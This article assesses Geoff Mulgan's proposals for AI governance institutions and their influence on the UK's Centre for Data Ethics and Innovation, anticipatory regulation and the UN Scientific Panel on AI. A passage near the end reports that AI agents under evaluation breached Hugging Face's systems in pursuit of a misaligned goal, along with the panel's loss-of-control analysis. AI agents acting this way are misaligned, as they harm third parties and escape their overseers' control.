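# Influence and criticisms of Geoff Mulgan's AI governance proposals

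## What Mulgan proposed and how influence can be judged

Since 2016, Sir Geoff Mulgan, a British academic and former government adviser, has proposed public institutions to govern artificial intelligence. His proposals include a national commission to inspect algorithms and a global observatory to collect facts about AI for governments. Several bodies with similar jobs now exist, including the scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. It is harder to establish whether Mulgan had much influence on any of them.

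### Career

Mulgan came to AI from government. He worked for the British state from 1997 to 2004, according to *Geoff Mulgan* (2025), a profile by the Geneva science foundation GESDA. He directed the Performance and Innovation Unit and the Strategy Unit, and was head of policy in the Prime Minister's office under Tony Blair. He then ran the Young Foundation, a centre for social innovation, and from 2011 to 2019 was chief executive of Nesta, the UK's innovation foundation. In *Quand la science rencontre le pouvoir, avec Geoff Mulgan* (2024), a Carnegie Council interview with Anja Kaspersen, he called himself "a boring bureaucrat" who likes making systems, rules and laws.

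Nesta gave Mulgan money to spend on AI in public services and a reason to talk to ministries. Around the end of 2017 he wrote that Nesta was discussing AI strategy with the governments of Estonia, Germany, France, the UK and the United Arab Emirates. In February 2020 he became professor of collective intelligence, public policy and social innovation at University College London, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Professor Sir Geoff Mulgan*. He also advises the European Parliament on science and technology. He co-founded the Institutional Architecture Lab, which began work in 2024 and helps governments and foundations design public bodies.

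Few people who write about AI governance have had this kind of access. It makes influence plausible but difficult to trace, since conversations with officials don't leave citations.

### The main proposals

The earliest proposal was the Machine Intelligence Commission, which Mulgan described in a talk to the Alan Turing Institute in London in February 2016. In *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*, he wrote that this public body would be able to "interrogate, inspect and influence" new technology. His argument was mostly about trust. He thought distrust had held back genetically modified crops and the use of personal health data, while research on human fertilisation had shown how an industry could earn public confidence. Britain's regulator in that field, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, decides which experiments are lawful and must explain its reasoning to the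 public. Mulgan later asked the Carnegie Council's listeners why AI had never had anything like it. By late 2017 Nesta had detailed designs for the commission, which by then included some formal powers to investigate and act.

Anticipatory regulation, a method that any number of bodies could use, followed in May 2017. From the 1970s onward, the prevailing theory held that rules should be constant, simple and predictable, and that regulators should not guess where a technology was heading. In the Innovation Growth Lab's *Anticipatory regulation* (2017), Mulgan argued that this approach works tolerably for stable industries but badly for fast-moving ones, where a small firm can become very large before a regulator pays it any attention. He wanted regulators to start early and revise often, using physical testbeds, large-scale public consultation, and sandboxes in which new firms try out products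 in close contact with the regulator. He described a more concrete version to the Carnegie Council, in which a regulator grants a temporary licence with conditions, tracks data on the results, and reviews the licence after a year. A Nesta working paper developed the idea further, starting from Mulgan's ten-part regulatory toolkit.

In July 2023, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed an international body, in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, that would assemble facts and analysis about AI and leave policy decisions to governments. Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does the same for climate science, though they wanted the observatory to work far faster. They gave it six functions, from logging incidents to publishing an annual report. Mulgan regards the observatory as a minimum step and a precondition for any global regulator.

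Mulgan's ideas about how such bodies should work internally come from his academic field, collective intelligence, which is the capacity of groups to think and decide together, often with the help of data and machines. He wrote about it in his 2017 book *Big Mind*, and he treats it as something designers can build into an institution. The observatory, for example, would gather contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens. *Designing New Institutions* (Mulgan, 2024) extends this into a general programme for designing public organisations, on the premise that businesses have experimented freely with new structures while governments have mostly kept to pyramid-shaped hierarchies.

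### Why institutions

All four proposals rest on the belief that principles and summits achieve little unless a competent public body has the job of acting on them. Mulgan made this case most bluntly in his late 2023 essay for Global Brief, *Not so Intelligent About Artificial Intelligence*. He criticised a 2015 declaration in which Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk and others called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of their largest systems for six months. He complained that neither document included any account of how this was to happen, and in his view nothing did happen. He contrasted them with the agreements on nuclear proliferation and ozone-depleting gases, where scientists and politicians each understood their roles. In the magazine *Noema* the same year, Mulgan and Siddarth also criticised international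 gatherings on AI for producing much hand-wringing and very few proposals.

He has held this view since. In the Oman Observer's *Building the next generation of public institutions* (2025), he wrote that some public services had used AI widely for twenty years, but the world was only starting to create institutions to govern it. In Philea's *The trouble with our institutions* (September 2026), he and Juha Leppänen, a co-founder of the Institutional Architecture Lab, wrote that "very little work" had gone into designing such institutions while AI was becoming part of daily life.

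That last claim is open to dispute. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, covers forty-nine proposals for new international AI bodies alone. Many of those are sketches, and Mulgan could fairly answer that they fall far short of a design with a budget, staff and legal powers. But any shortage is of detailed work and political will more than of ideas.

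Mulgan does not think that founding an institution is enough. In *Designing new public institutions for the UK in the 2020s and beyond* (May 2024), he listed short-lived British bodies, including the Audit Commission and the UK Film Council. He suspected that governments had created too many of them to give an appearance of action. He conceded that a badly conceived body can win a day's headlines and then absorb money and management time to little effect. His argument therefore depends heavily on institutions being "competent", and the belief is hard to test because any institution that fails can be called the wrong sort.

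### The thousand-cell matrix

Mulgan bases his case for many institutions, rather than one powerful AI regulator, on what he calls the thousand-cell matrix. It began as a table in the *Noema* essay, where Mulgan and Siddarth set out three columns of eight entries each and asked readers to imagine them as the axes of a cube.

| Axis | Entries |
|---|---|
| Harm | Misinformation, bias, disruption, disaster, economic impoverishment, monopoly, abuse, distrust |
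| Domain | Media, politics, health, war, finance, trade, education, policing |
| Response | Legal liability; transparency rules; safety standards; bans; sandboxes and other anticipatory methods; licensing; voluntary codes; public data and education |

Each cell combines one harm, one domain and one response. With eight of each, there are 512 cells, which fits the essay's phrase "many hundreds of cells". The "thousand" appeared later, in Global Brief, and is probably a round number, although two more entries on each axis would give exactly 1,000.

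Very little of a transparency rule designed to address bias in policing carries over to finance. A police force might use software that predicts where crime will occur and that learned from past arrests. Arrests depend partly on where officers were already patrolling, so the software may keep sending them back to the same neighbourhoods. A transparency rule might require the force to disclose where the data came from and how the software reaches its predictions. Somebody would have to decide whether the disclosure goes to the public, to defence lawyers or only to an inspector, and how much the force may withhold for operational reasons. In finance, the software scores loan applicants, the disclosure goes to a rejected customer, and a financial regulator with different powers enforces the rule.

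Mulgan concludes from this that licences for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, cannot be enough. In Global Brief he complained that many scientists talk as if generic licensing or safety rules would be sufficient, and called this "quite wrong". Licensing is one of the eight responses in the cube, so it accounts for 64 of the 512 cells. The crime-prediction software in the policing example may be a modest statistical program with no frontier model in it, in which case a frontier-model licence would not cover it. The Dutch welfare payment scandals that Mulgan and Siddarth cite reached a crisis point in 2020, before large language models were in wide public use.

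The argument is sound as far as it goes, but counting cells makes it look stronger than it is, because the cells are not equally important. Someone who fears a catastrophe above all could accept the whole matrix and still put most of the effort into the few cells that combine disaster with licensing or bans. When thousands of products depend on a handful of models, one licence condition may also reduce harm in many domains at once. The matrix includes no method for deciding which cells to fill first or which to leave empty. Mulgan objects to licensing as the whole answer, but his version of anticipatory regulation does rely on temporary licences.

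Mulgan usually illustrates the matrix with the car. Governments made cars tolerable through speed limits, road markings, driving tests, seatbelts, emissions standards, rules against drink-driving and, later, speed bumps in residential streets, rather than through a single law on car safety. Mulgan told the Carnegie Council that drivers are kept in check partly by law and partly by custom, and he expects a similar mixture for AI. Institutions multiplied along with the rules, and most countries now have separate arrangements for licensing vehicles, testing drivers, managing highways and taxing motorists. Mulgan calls this pattern a "lattice" and expects AI to follow it. He makes the same point about finance, where pensions, mortgages and insurance each have their own rules.

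The comparison with cars works well against anyone who hopes for a single AI law, but it fits less well with anticipatory regulation. By Mulgan's own account, the rules for cars accumulated over more than a century, as people learned what cars did to streets and to children's lungs. That is close to the slow, reactive process that anticipatory regulation is supposed to replace. The comparison illustrates what a finished system of AI rules might look like, but it offers little help with building one quickly.

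### Four grades of evidence

Evidence for claims that Mulgan influenced policy varies widely in quality and can be sorted into four grades: credit, adoption, resemblance and self-report.

Credit means that a government or official body names Mulgan or one of his proposals as a source for something it did, for example in a white paper, a resolution or an agency's founding document. This is the best evidence available, but it is not conclusive, because officials sometimes cite a well-known name to lend authority to a decision they have already made.

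Adoption means that people outside government cite a proposal and use it in their own work. There is some evidence of this for the observatory. The Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, included it in a wider framework for the international governance of AI. The Council also notes that Adam Day of the United Nations University referred to the observatory in his 2024 book *The Forever Crisis*. A mention in a book shows that an informed person knew of the idea, but that is much less than building a programme around it.

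Self-report covers claims by Mulgan or by organisations he has led. In Global Brief, he claimed to have outlined national AI regulators eight years earlier. The 2016 talk roughly supports that date, but being early does not show that anyone listened. GESDA's profile includes the broader statement that many ideas he has worked on, including open data and collective intelligence, became mainstream, but it does not identify a government that got any of them from him. The Nesta working paper that builds on his toolkit also counts as self-report, because he ran Nesta for most of a decade.

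Resemblance, where a new institution looks like something Mulgan proposed but nobody credits him, is the most tempting grade and needs the most care. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely the resemblance would be if Mulgan had influenced the designers than if he had not. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, the resemblance barely changes the odds that he influenced them.

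A design like the observatory's would probably be almost as likely to appear without Mulgan's influence as with it. *International AI Institutions* describes six other proposals for similar scientific bodies. In 2018, five years before the observatory, France and Canada proposed an intergovernmental panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, which became the Global Partnership on AI. Luke Kemp and colleagues supported such a panel at about the same time, as did Nicolas Miailhe. Lewis Ho and colleagues later proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman a global scientific body, and Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues a panel on information technology. Mulgan and colleagues acknowledged drawing on previous proposals, and Mulgan and Siddarth wrote that the idea had been "in play for several years". A diplomat who had never heard of Mulgan could have reached much the same design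 by reading any of the other proposals, or just by thinking about the IPCC.

Mulgan's influence on anticipatory regulation is even harder to judge, because he was partly naming things that regulators already did. His 2017 article pointed to the sandboxes of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and he had heard that more than 24 countries were trying to set up their own. A sandbox that opened in 2020 could therefore have followed the Financial Conduct Authority's example without any influence from him.

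A resemblance between a proposal and a later institution is stronger evidence of influence when the shared feature is unusual. Mulgan and colleagues suggested that the observatory might encourage whistleblowers with methods like the US government's generous incentives, a detail missing from the review's summaries of the six rival proposals. If a new international body adopted such methods, that would be better evidence of their influence than if it published another annual report. Influence can also be underestimated, because officials seldom record where an idea came from. Mulgan has spent much of his career advising governments in private and will have had some effects that no public document shows.

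Criticism must be sorted similarly, because few published critics mention Mulgan by name. An objection to IPCC-style panels for AI may well apply to the observatory, but the critic may never have read the observatory proposal, for which Mulgan shares responsibility with five other people.

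## The British commission and anticipatory regulation

The Machine Intelligence Commission has the best-documented influence of any of Mulgan's proposals, because a parliamentary committee and the British government both cited it. Britain then created a public body for AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but it could only give advice, and the government closed its board in 2023. Anticipatory regulation has been more successful, as successive British governments kept adding to it, although there is less evidence that they got the idea from Mulgan or Nesta.

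### The commission Mulgan had in mind

Besides human fertilisation, Mulgan took biotech and energy as models for the commission. He argued for it more fully a few months later, at the launch of a government framework on the ethics of data science. In the text of that speech, Nesta's *Political arithmetic*, he said that general principles settle few questions because people will share even sensitive data for one purpose and refuse it for another, so somebody has to work through particular cases in public. He thought it neither fair nor realistic to leave this to private firms.

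It is less clear how much power Mulgan wanted the commission to have. His favourite model, the fertilisation authority, can refuse a licence, but Nesta mentioned only some formal powers to investigate and act. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) compared the proposed commission's powers with those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body that investigated and published reports for four decades but did not issue licences. On that reading, Mulgan wanted the commission to be more an investigator than a licensing authority.

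### From the Commons committee to the Centre

The MPs had taken up AI after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its policy. They quoted Mulgan's complaint that "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done", and recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute. The commission would set principles, advise ministers on regulation and run a public dialogue. The MPs thought it too soon for sector-wide rules, and they did not ask for the commission to have any power to inspect.

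Research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had asked for a commission like Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into IVF, so Mulgan was not MPs' only source, even for the comparison with IVF.

The Conservatives made a commitment on data ethics in their 2017 manifesto, the Chancellor funded the Centre in that November's budget, and Theresa May presented the plan at Davos in January 2018. Mulgan immediately welcomed it in a Nesta statement, calling the new body "similar" to the one he had proposed and saying that the government had struck the right balance between innovation and ethics. By July, Nesta was telling journalists that the government was implementing its Machine Intelligence Commission "in the form of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation". By then, the government had opened a consultation in which it ruled out giving the Centre any regulatory role.

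Official documents support part of Nesta's claim. An annex to the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) lists Mulgan's paper among fourteen reports and initiatives that ministers called "an important foundation for the design of the Centre". But a footnote in the same document, giving the sources of the call for a new data body, does not cite Nesta. It cites the British Academy and Royal Society, the Royal Statistical Society and an earlier Commons report. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) likewise traces the Centre partly to the two academies.

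The Centre's first chair, Roger Taylor, gave a similar account to MPs in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019). He said the Royal Society and a House of Lords committee had raised the problems the Centre was meant to solve. He mentioned Nesta only as an organisation with experience of consulting the public.

Matthew Hancock, the minister who shared the platform with Mulgan at the 2016 launch, also signed the foreword to the 2018 consultation, so he had probably heard Mulgan argue for a commission in person. Mulgan was an early advocate among several, and the government acknowledged him as one of them. Nesta went well beyond this when it said that ministers were implementing its proposal.

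### What the government built

| | Mulgan's commission (2016) | The MPs' commission (2016) | The Centre (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Guide norms and rules; influence how the technology develops | Set principles; advise ministers; run public dialogue | Find gaps in regulation; spread good practice; advise ministers |
| Power to investigate | Some formal powers | None recommended | None |
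| Home | A new public institution | The Alan Turing Institute | A committee inside a government department |

The power to investigate was already gone by October 2016, when the MPs reported. Darren Jones, an MP on the committee, later asked Taylor what powers the Centre would have if the welfare department refused to cooperate. "None," Taylor replied, apart from the power to tell people what had happened.

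Jones then described an ethics review of software that a police force used to predict crime. The suppliers had declared their algorithms commercially sensitive, and the academics doing the review received documents that were almost entirely blacked out. The police still felt they had had their ethics review. A right of inspection is meant for this kind of situation. Taylor's alternative was to work with regulators that could demand information, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, though these arrangements were still informal.

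The government promised to put the Centre on a statutory footing, which would have secured its independence in law. Until then, it would be an advisory committee of the culture and digital department, staffed by that department's civil servants, according to the UK government's consultation response, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). The chair had to agree each year's work with the minister. As safeguards, the government undertook to answer substantive recommendations within six months, and the minister would lay the Centre's annual report before Parliament. Taylor supported a statute in principle but told MPs that the lack of one would not make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board would behave independently anyway. He was too optimistic, because a minister can close a committee that has no basis in law without asking Parliament.

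The Centre was also short of money, with £2.5 million for its first full year and £9 million over three years. Taylor said that even in its existing form, it would need a larger budget to cover what the public could reasonably expect. He also ruled out any real effort to raise public awareness with the money available, although public dialogue had been central to Mulgan's case.

The Centre did useful work. It reviewed algorithmic bias and online targeting, and helped develop a standard under which public bodies publish details of the algorithms they use. But the government closed its advisory board in September 2023, and in February 2024 it renamed what was left the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team of officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The promised statute was never enacted, and in 2026 Britain still had no commission of the kind Mulgan proposed.

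### Was the design at fault?

Bodies like the Centre are often criticised as too underfunded and too weak to matter. *An Ethical AI Future*, from the cross-party Westminster think tank Policy Connect, called for a single central AI body with its own statute, proper resources and "strong regulatory authority". Policy Connect was, if anything, asking for a stronger version of Mulgan's commission rather than criticising him.

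The objection therefore applies mainly to the government. Mulgan's design remains untested because ministers left its most important feature out of the body they created. The history of IVF regulation, which he often cites, also suggests that a body can start weak and still succeed. Warnock reported in 1984, the medical profession ran a voluntary licensing body from 1985, and Parliament passed a law in 1990. The Centre was supposed to move from trial to statute in a similar way.

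But Mulgan praised the Centre's balance before anyone had settled its powers, and Nesta claimed credit for the Centre after the government had said that it would not regulate. That makes it harder to blame the Centre's weakness entirely on others. His plan was also easy to dilute, because a minister could create a respected national body on AI, leave out the powers that would annoy companies, and still be praised for acting.

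Lack of money can't be the whole explanation. In November 2023, two months after closing the Centre's board, the government launched the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. The institute tests advanced models, which is much closer to "interrogate and inspect" than anything the Centre did, but at first it relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. Ministers were willing to fund a public body once they thought the problem urgent, but they were slower to compel companies to open their systems. By 2026, Mulgan was also blaming obstruction by the industry.

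Mulgan has complained that Britain relied on its existing regulators instead. The government reasoned that it already had a strong network of regulators, so any new powers should probably go to them. Taylor put the case well when he told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that a financial regulator has to answer for the financial system whether humans or machines are running it, and cannot hand responsibility for the machines to another agency. Mulgan's own thousand-cell matrix also supports relying on existing regulators, since it implies different rules for different fields.

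His complaint is stronger where no existing regulator is paying much attention. Taylor himself gave the example of hiring, where employers were widely using AI to sort CVs with less scrutiny than similar tools received in criminal justice. A general commission could have looked at this without waiting for a sector regulator to take an interest.

### How anticipatory regulation works

Mulgan's idea of anticipatory regulation included sandboxes, testbeds and public consultation. In Nesta's *Why regulation needs an overhaul*, he also wanted regulators to use open data to increase competition, and to judge firms by outcomes rather than by whether they followed a set process.

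Open banking is the best worked example. A bank that has held a café's account for ten years can judge from its monthly takings whether it is safe to lend to, but a rival lender can't see those figures. Under open banking, the café can share its data with another firm, which might offer a cheaper loan or an app that warns when cash will run short. As well as policing the market, the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, helped competitors enter it by requiring the big banks to finance innovations that would use the data. Nesta started the Open Up Challenge as part of this package, with £5 million for apps and tools to help small businesses.

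The banks took part because a regulator with legal powers required them to, but the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had no such powers over AI companies.

Open banking is also one of the less ambitious uses of the approach under Nesta's own classification. *A working model for anticipatory regulation*, a Nesta working paper by its head of technology futures Harry Armstrong and colleagues, divides the methods into three modes.

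| Mode | What changes | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The product, to fit existing rules | The regulator and innovating firms |
| Adaptive | The product and, where necessary, the rules | Established companies and others in the industry as well |
| Anticipatory | Rules and standards develop along with the technology | Cities, civil society and citizens as well |

Armstrong and colleagues put open data schemes in the advisory mode and the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox in the adaptive one. Their examples of the full anticipatory mode include Singapore's work on self-driving vehicles. Singapore's transport authority relaxed its rules to allow trials on public roads, a committee from government and industry oversaw the programme, and a research centre tested the vehicles in and outside the laboratory. Armstrong and colleagues found little evidence that any regulator was working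 across all three modes.

### From Nesta's papers into government

Nesta says in *How does anticipatory regulation work?* that it coined the phrase in 2017 and that its work influenced the £10 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which pays British regulators to try new methods. This is Nesta's own account, but it is more specific than most such claims. The working paper had recommended an innovation fund to help regulators "test, experiment and adopt new methods", and the government set up a fund with that purpose.

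If Nesta deserves credit for the fund, much of it should go to Armstrong and his colleagues. They started from Mulgan's toolkit but added case studies, interviews and workshops with regulators, and the recommendation to create a fund.

The fund's first round supported 15 projects with an average of about £670,000 each. A second round divided £3.7 million among 21 projects, or about £176,000 each. Mulgan noted that the early projects ranged from AI in legal services to automated boats. Grants of this size can pay for a trial and some specialist staff for a year or two, but they are too small to rebuild a regulator.

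In June 2019 the white paper *Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* announced a Regulatory Horizons Council, a group of independent experts who advise ministers on the rules that new technologies will need. In October 2024 a Labour government launched the Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up approvals and bring the work of the council and the fund together. The approach thus survived a change of governing party, which came after the Centre's board had ceased to exist. But the link to Nesta weakens with each new institution, because by 2024 an official could have learned the whole approach from earlier British practice.

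Influence abroad is even harder to establish. In 2021 the OECD adopted a recommendation on "agile" regulatory governance that has much in common with Nesta's approach. A Canadian government wiki holds slides by Armstrong on the subject, which shows some interest there but not that any Canadian regulator changed what it did. Nesta seems to have borrowed from Singapore rather than influenced it. Singapore's programme for self-driving vehicles, which Nesta used as a case study, began in 2014, three years before Nesta had a name for the approach.

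### Staff, money and capture

These methods demand a lot of regulators, who Mulgan said would need to know how to design experiments, handle data and engage the public. In his 2017 Innovation Growth Lab article, he conceded that regulators had limited resources and that anticipatory regulation had no professionals or handbooks. Part of his answer was to use data to predict where problems were likely, so that inspectors could concentrate there. That helps with routine inspection but does less for a sandbox, where officials have to spend time with each firm.

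Leighton Andrews, a professor at Cardiff Business School, asked in *Algorithms, regulation and governance readiness* whether British government had the capacity to deal with algorithms. He described an imbalance of information, resources and power in favour of the large technology companies. He borrowed the term "information subsidy" for the research, speeches and briefings that companies supply at less than it would cost officials to gather the information themselves. This material helps officials but also shapes how they understand the problem. Facebook, for instance, presented at a private seminar on algorithms for the Commons committee that later questioned Taylor. Andrews cited Mulgan's 2016 paper only in a list of reports, and he criticised the state of British government, not Mulgan's proposals.

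His argument nonetheless applies with some force to anticipatory regulation, which brings regulators closer to firms that know far more than they do. The approach also gives regulators a reason to be accommodating. Armstrong and colleagues presented it partly as a way to attract new industries to Britain after Brexit, and Nesta described Singapore's "never say no" attitude to new business models as part of a success story. A regulator that has spent a year helping a company test a product may find it awkward to ban that product. During the government's consultation, charities and academics similarly doubted that the Centre could challenge unethical practice while staying close to business.

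Mulgan anticipated some of this, writing in 2017 that greater transparency was needed "to protect against capture and gaming". He wanted regulators to consult thousands of people instead of a handful of big firms, and pointed to vTaiwan, an online process for public deliberation on new rules. He has also rejected the idea that less regulation is always better, citing the damage that under-regulated finance did. *Renewing Regulation*, Nesta's 2019 report, likewise held that the principles of anticipatory regulation imply neither more regulation nor less.

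One of Mulgan's examples weakens his argument. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian. Mulgan blamed the programme's collapse on a lack of public involvement and said that human error, not the machine, had caused the accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board did find that the safety driver was looking at a phone, but it also faulted Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of the testing. More public meetings in Tempe would not have fixed either problem. A regulator that adopts methods such as live experiments without the staff to run them risks the same poor oversight.

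Transparency is similarly limited as a defence against regulatory capture. Even a regulator that publishes the minutes of every meeting with a company cannot check what the company said unless it has its own engineers and a legal right to examine the system.

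## The Global AI Observatory and the UN Scientific Panel

In July 2023, Mulgan and five co-authors proposed a Global AI Observatory to address the shortage of reliable facts about AI. Two years later, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel that does about half of what they proposed for the observatory. The panel publishes assessments and has responded quickly to one serious incident, but it keeps no register of AI systems, runs no incident database and cannot make companies disclose anything. There is little evidence that Mulgan influenced its design.

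### What the observatory was for

Mulgan's co-authors were Thomas Malone of MIT, Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, Metagovernance Project director Joshua Tan, and Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project. Mulgan and his colleagues found it odd that people knew so little about what was happening in a field founded on data, and complained that developers kept much of the most important work secret. They proposed six functions for the observatory.

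The first was a global database of incidents. Each report would follow a standard form covering the system's purpose, how its developers trained and evaluated it, and what happened. Suppose a hospital in Lyon finds that a program for sorting emergency patients underrates chest pain in women. With a standard report, a hospital in Nairobi using the same underlying model could look for the fault before it harmed a patient.

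A registry would list the AI systems with the largest effects, judged by how many people they reached, for how many hours, and how much was at stake. Ideally, the observatory would also set rules for outside access to the models. The other four functions were closer to ordinary research and advice: shared data on spending and uses, working groups on subjects such as jobs and healthcare, policy options including model laws, and an annual report with forecasts.

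*The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues for MIT's business school, leaves out the spending data and the model laws. Dropping the laws made sense, because drafting them is hard to reconcile with a promise to leave prescription to governments.

The authors also followed the IPCC in proposing that member organisations nominate the experts. They departed from the IPCC's model on speed, public contributions and rewards for whistleblowers.

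A larger difference, which the proposal did not dwell on, is access to evidence. The IPCC reviews published research on a climate that scientists can measure independently, whereas AI companies can keep their test results secret. An observatory that reviewed only published work would therefore miss much of what its founders wanted to know.

### Who took it up

The clearest adopter is the Carnegie Council, which also published the proposal. *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), which the Council wrote with the engineering association IEEE, includes the observatory as one of five parts of an international system. A separate body would have limited powers to enforce standards. In this version, the observatory would keep four registries, including one that traced the origins of data, code and models. An existing neutral organisation could run the observatory without waiting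 for a new global body.

The framework does adopt the observatory, but it comes from people close to Mulgan. He took part in the workshops behind it, and it appeared one day before his article. Both texts describe forecasts of technologies "likely to go live in the succeeding two to three years", so they probably share a draft. Wendell Wallach, Anka Reuel and Anja Kaspersen also adopt the observatory by name in a paper on international AI governance, but Wallach and Kaspersen were senior fellows at the Council, and Kaspersen has interviewed Mulgan for it. Adam Day's reference to the observatory in *The Forever Crisis* is better evidence of interest outside this group, although he only mentions the proposal.

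The workshops brought Mulgan together with UN officials. UNESCO hosted one in Paris, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, hosted the other in Geneva. The ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, took part. António Guterres said in the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that both agencies now supply staff to the UN Scientific Panel's secretariat. Mulgan's ideas could have reached the UN this way, but contact alone is weak evidence that they did, and the Council stressed that attending a workshop did not imply endorsement.

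### What the UN created

The UN's *FAQ* traces the panel to other sources, namely the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024, and the recommendations of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the advisory body's 2024 final report, argued that AI needs a global approach because it crosses borders, and recommended a scientific panel.

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings but cannot regulate anyone. More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, and Guterres proposed 40 of them. The Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

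The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

In September the panel published its first thematic brief. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the agents had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

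| Observatory's function (2023) | What the UN Scientific Panel does (2026) | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Global incident database | Has assessed one major incident; runs no database | Mostly not |
| Registry of important systems, with rules on access to models | Nothing comparable | No |
| Shared data on spending, location and uses | Summarises existing research on trends | Partly |
| Working groups on social impacts | Covers the economy, health, education, human rights and child safety | Largely |
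| Policy options and model laws | Reviews approaches to governance but drafts no laws | Mostly not |
| Annual report with forecasts | Preliminary report in July 2026; the next is for May 2027 | Yes |

The panel has done best on speed. It produced its first report in four months, whereas an IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, according to Tony Oweke's June 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes that the IPCC's long cycles do allow extensive review. The panel's thematic briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports, and it released its brief on Hugging Face in an unedited version.

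The most important gaps are the incident database and the registry, which would require companies to hand over information. The OECD already tracks AI incidents, but largely through news reports, so it misses incidents that companies keep secret. The UN Scientific Panel has a related problem. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, then bases many of its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers. Better review would help a little, but the panel would still lack an independent source of facts. Providing one was the observatory's main purpose.

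### How much came from Mulgan

The observatory and the panel mostly share features that any "IPCC for AI" would have, such as regular reports, a wide range of experts and a separation between science and policy. France and Canada had suggested a panel of this kind in 2018. The panel lacks the observatory's more unusual features, such as rewards for whistleblowers. It plans consultations, but nothing as large as the contributions Mulgan wanted from thousands of scientists and citizens.

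The UN also departed from the IPCC's model in places where Mulgan had followed it. He wanted governments to be among the observatory's members and member organisations to nominate its experts. The UN instead held an open call for applications and tried to keep governments at a distance from the panel's work. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a modest link through which governments could give guidance, and that the Global North fervently opposed it.

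The negotiators also had newer and more specific advice from the Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative. Its *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a mandate and working arrangements, and its authors revised it to respond to the draft resolution of March 2025. Negotiators looking for wording that spring would have found it more useful than a two-year-old article about an observatory.

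Mulgan's influence on the panel was therefore probably small. He and his co-authors helped make the idea familiar, but so did several other groups, and no known UN document credits them.

### Would states ever agree?

Sceptics have long argued that rival powers will not accept international institutions for AI. Huw Roberts and colleagues made a careful version of this case in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024), arguing that competition between states and the poor condition of existing international bodies made a powerful new central institution unlikely. They preferred to strengthen the existing bodies. Their criticism was of centralised institutions in general, and states could agree much more easily on an observatory without enforcement powers.

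Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) is more pessimistic. It describes cooperation on AI as "near impossible" because of geopolitical change, weak institutions and the imbalance between public bodies and private companies. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and so, in Chatham House's view, has no incentive to constrain them. Durable governance may come only after a crisis, once inaction is worse for governments than coordination.

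The panel's creation disproves the strongest form of this objection, since states agreed by consensus to create a global scientific body and it was at work within a year. Mulgan and colleagues had called an observatory the most feasible step, and they were right on that narrow point.

But states agreed to very little. Oweke describes the founding resolution as vague, because governments could not settle on fuller principles and left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. Six months later the United States, which has the most important AI companies, voted against the panel's members. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* objects that the UN cannot enforce anything and that its resolutions will be impotent if the United States or China withdraws. This is a serious problem for a registry, because only governments with authority over the companies could make them contribute.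 It matters less for a scientific report, which the panel can publish without American approval.

The panel therefore shows that states will accept an advisory body that has no powers. Mulgan sees the observatory as a precondition for regulation, so his argument also needs such advice to lead to regulation. The IPCC is an awkward precedent for this. It began work in 1988, but governments did not reach the Paris Agreement until 2015, and under that agreement each country sets its own target for cutting emissions.

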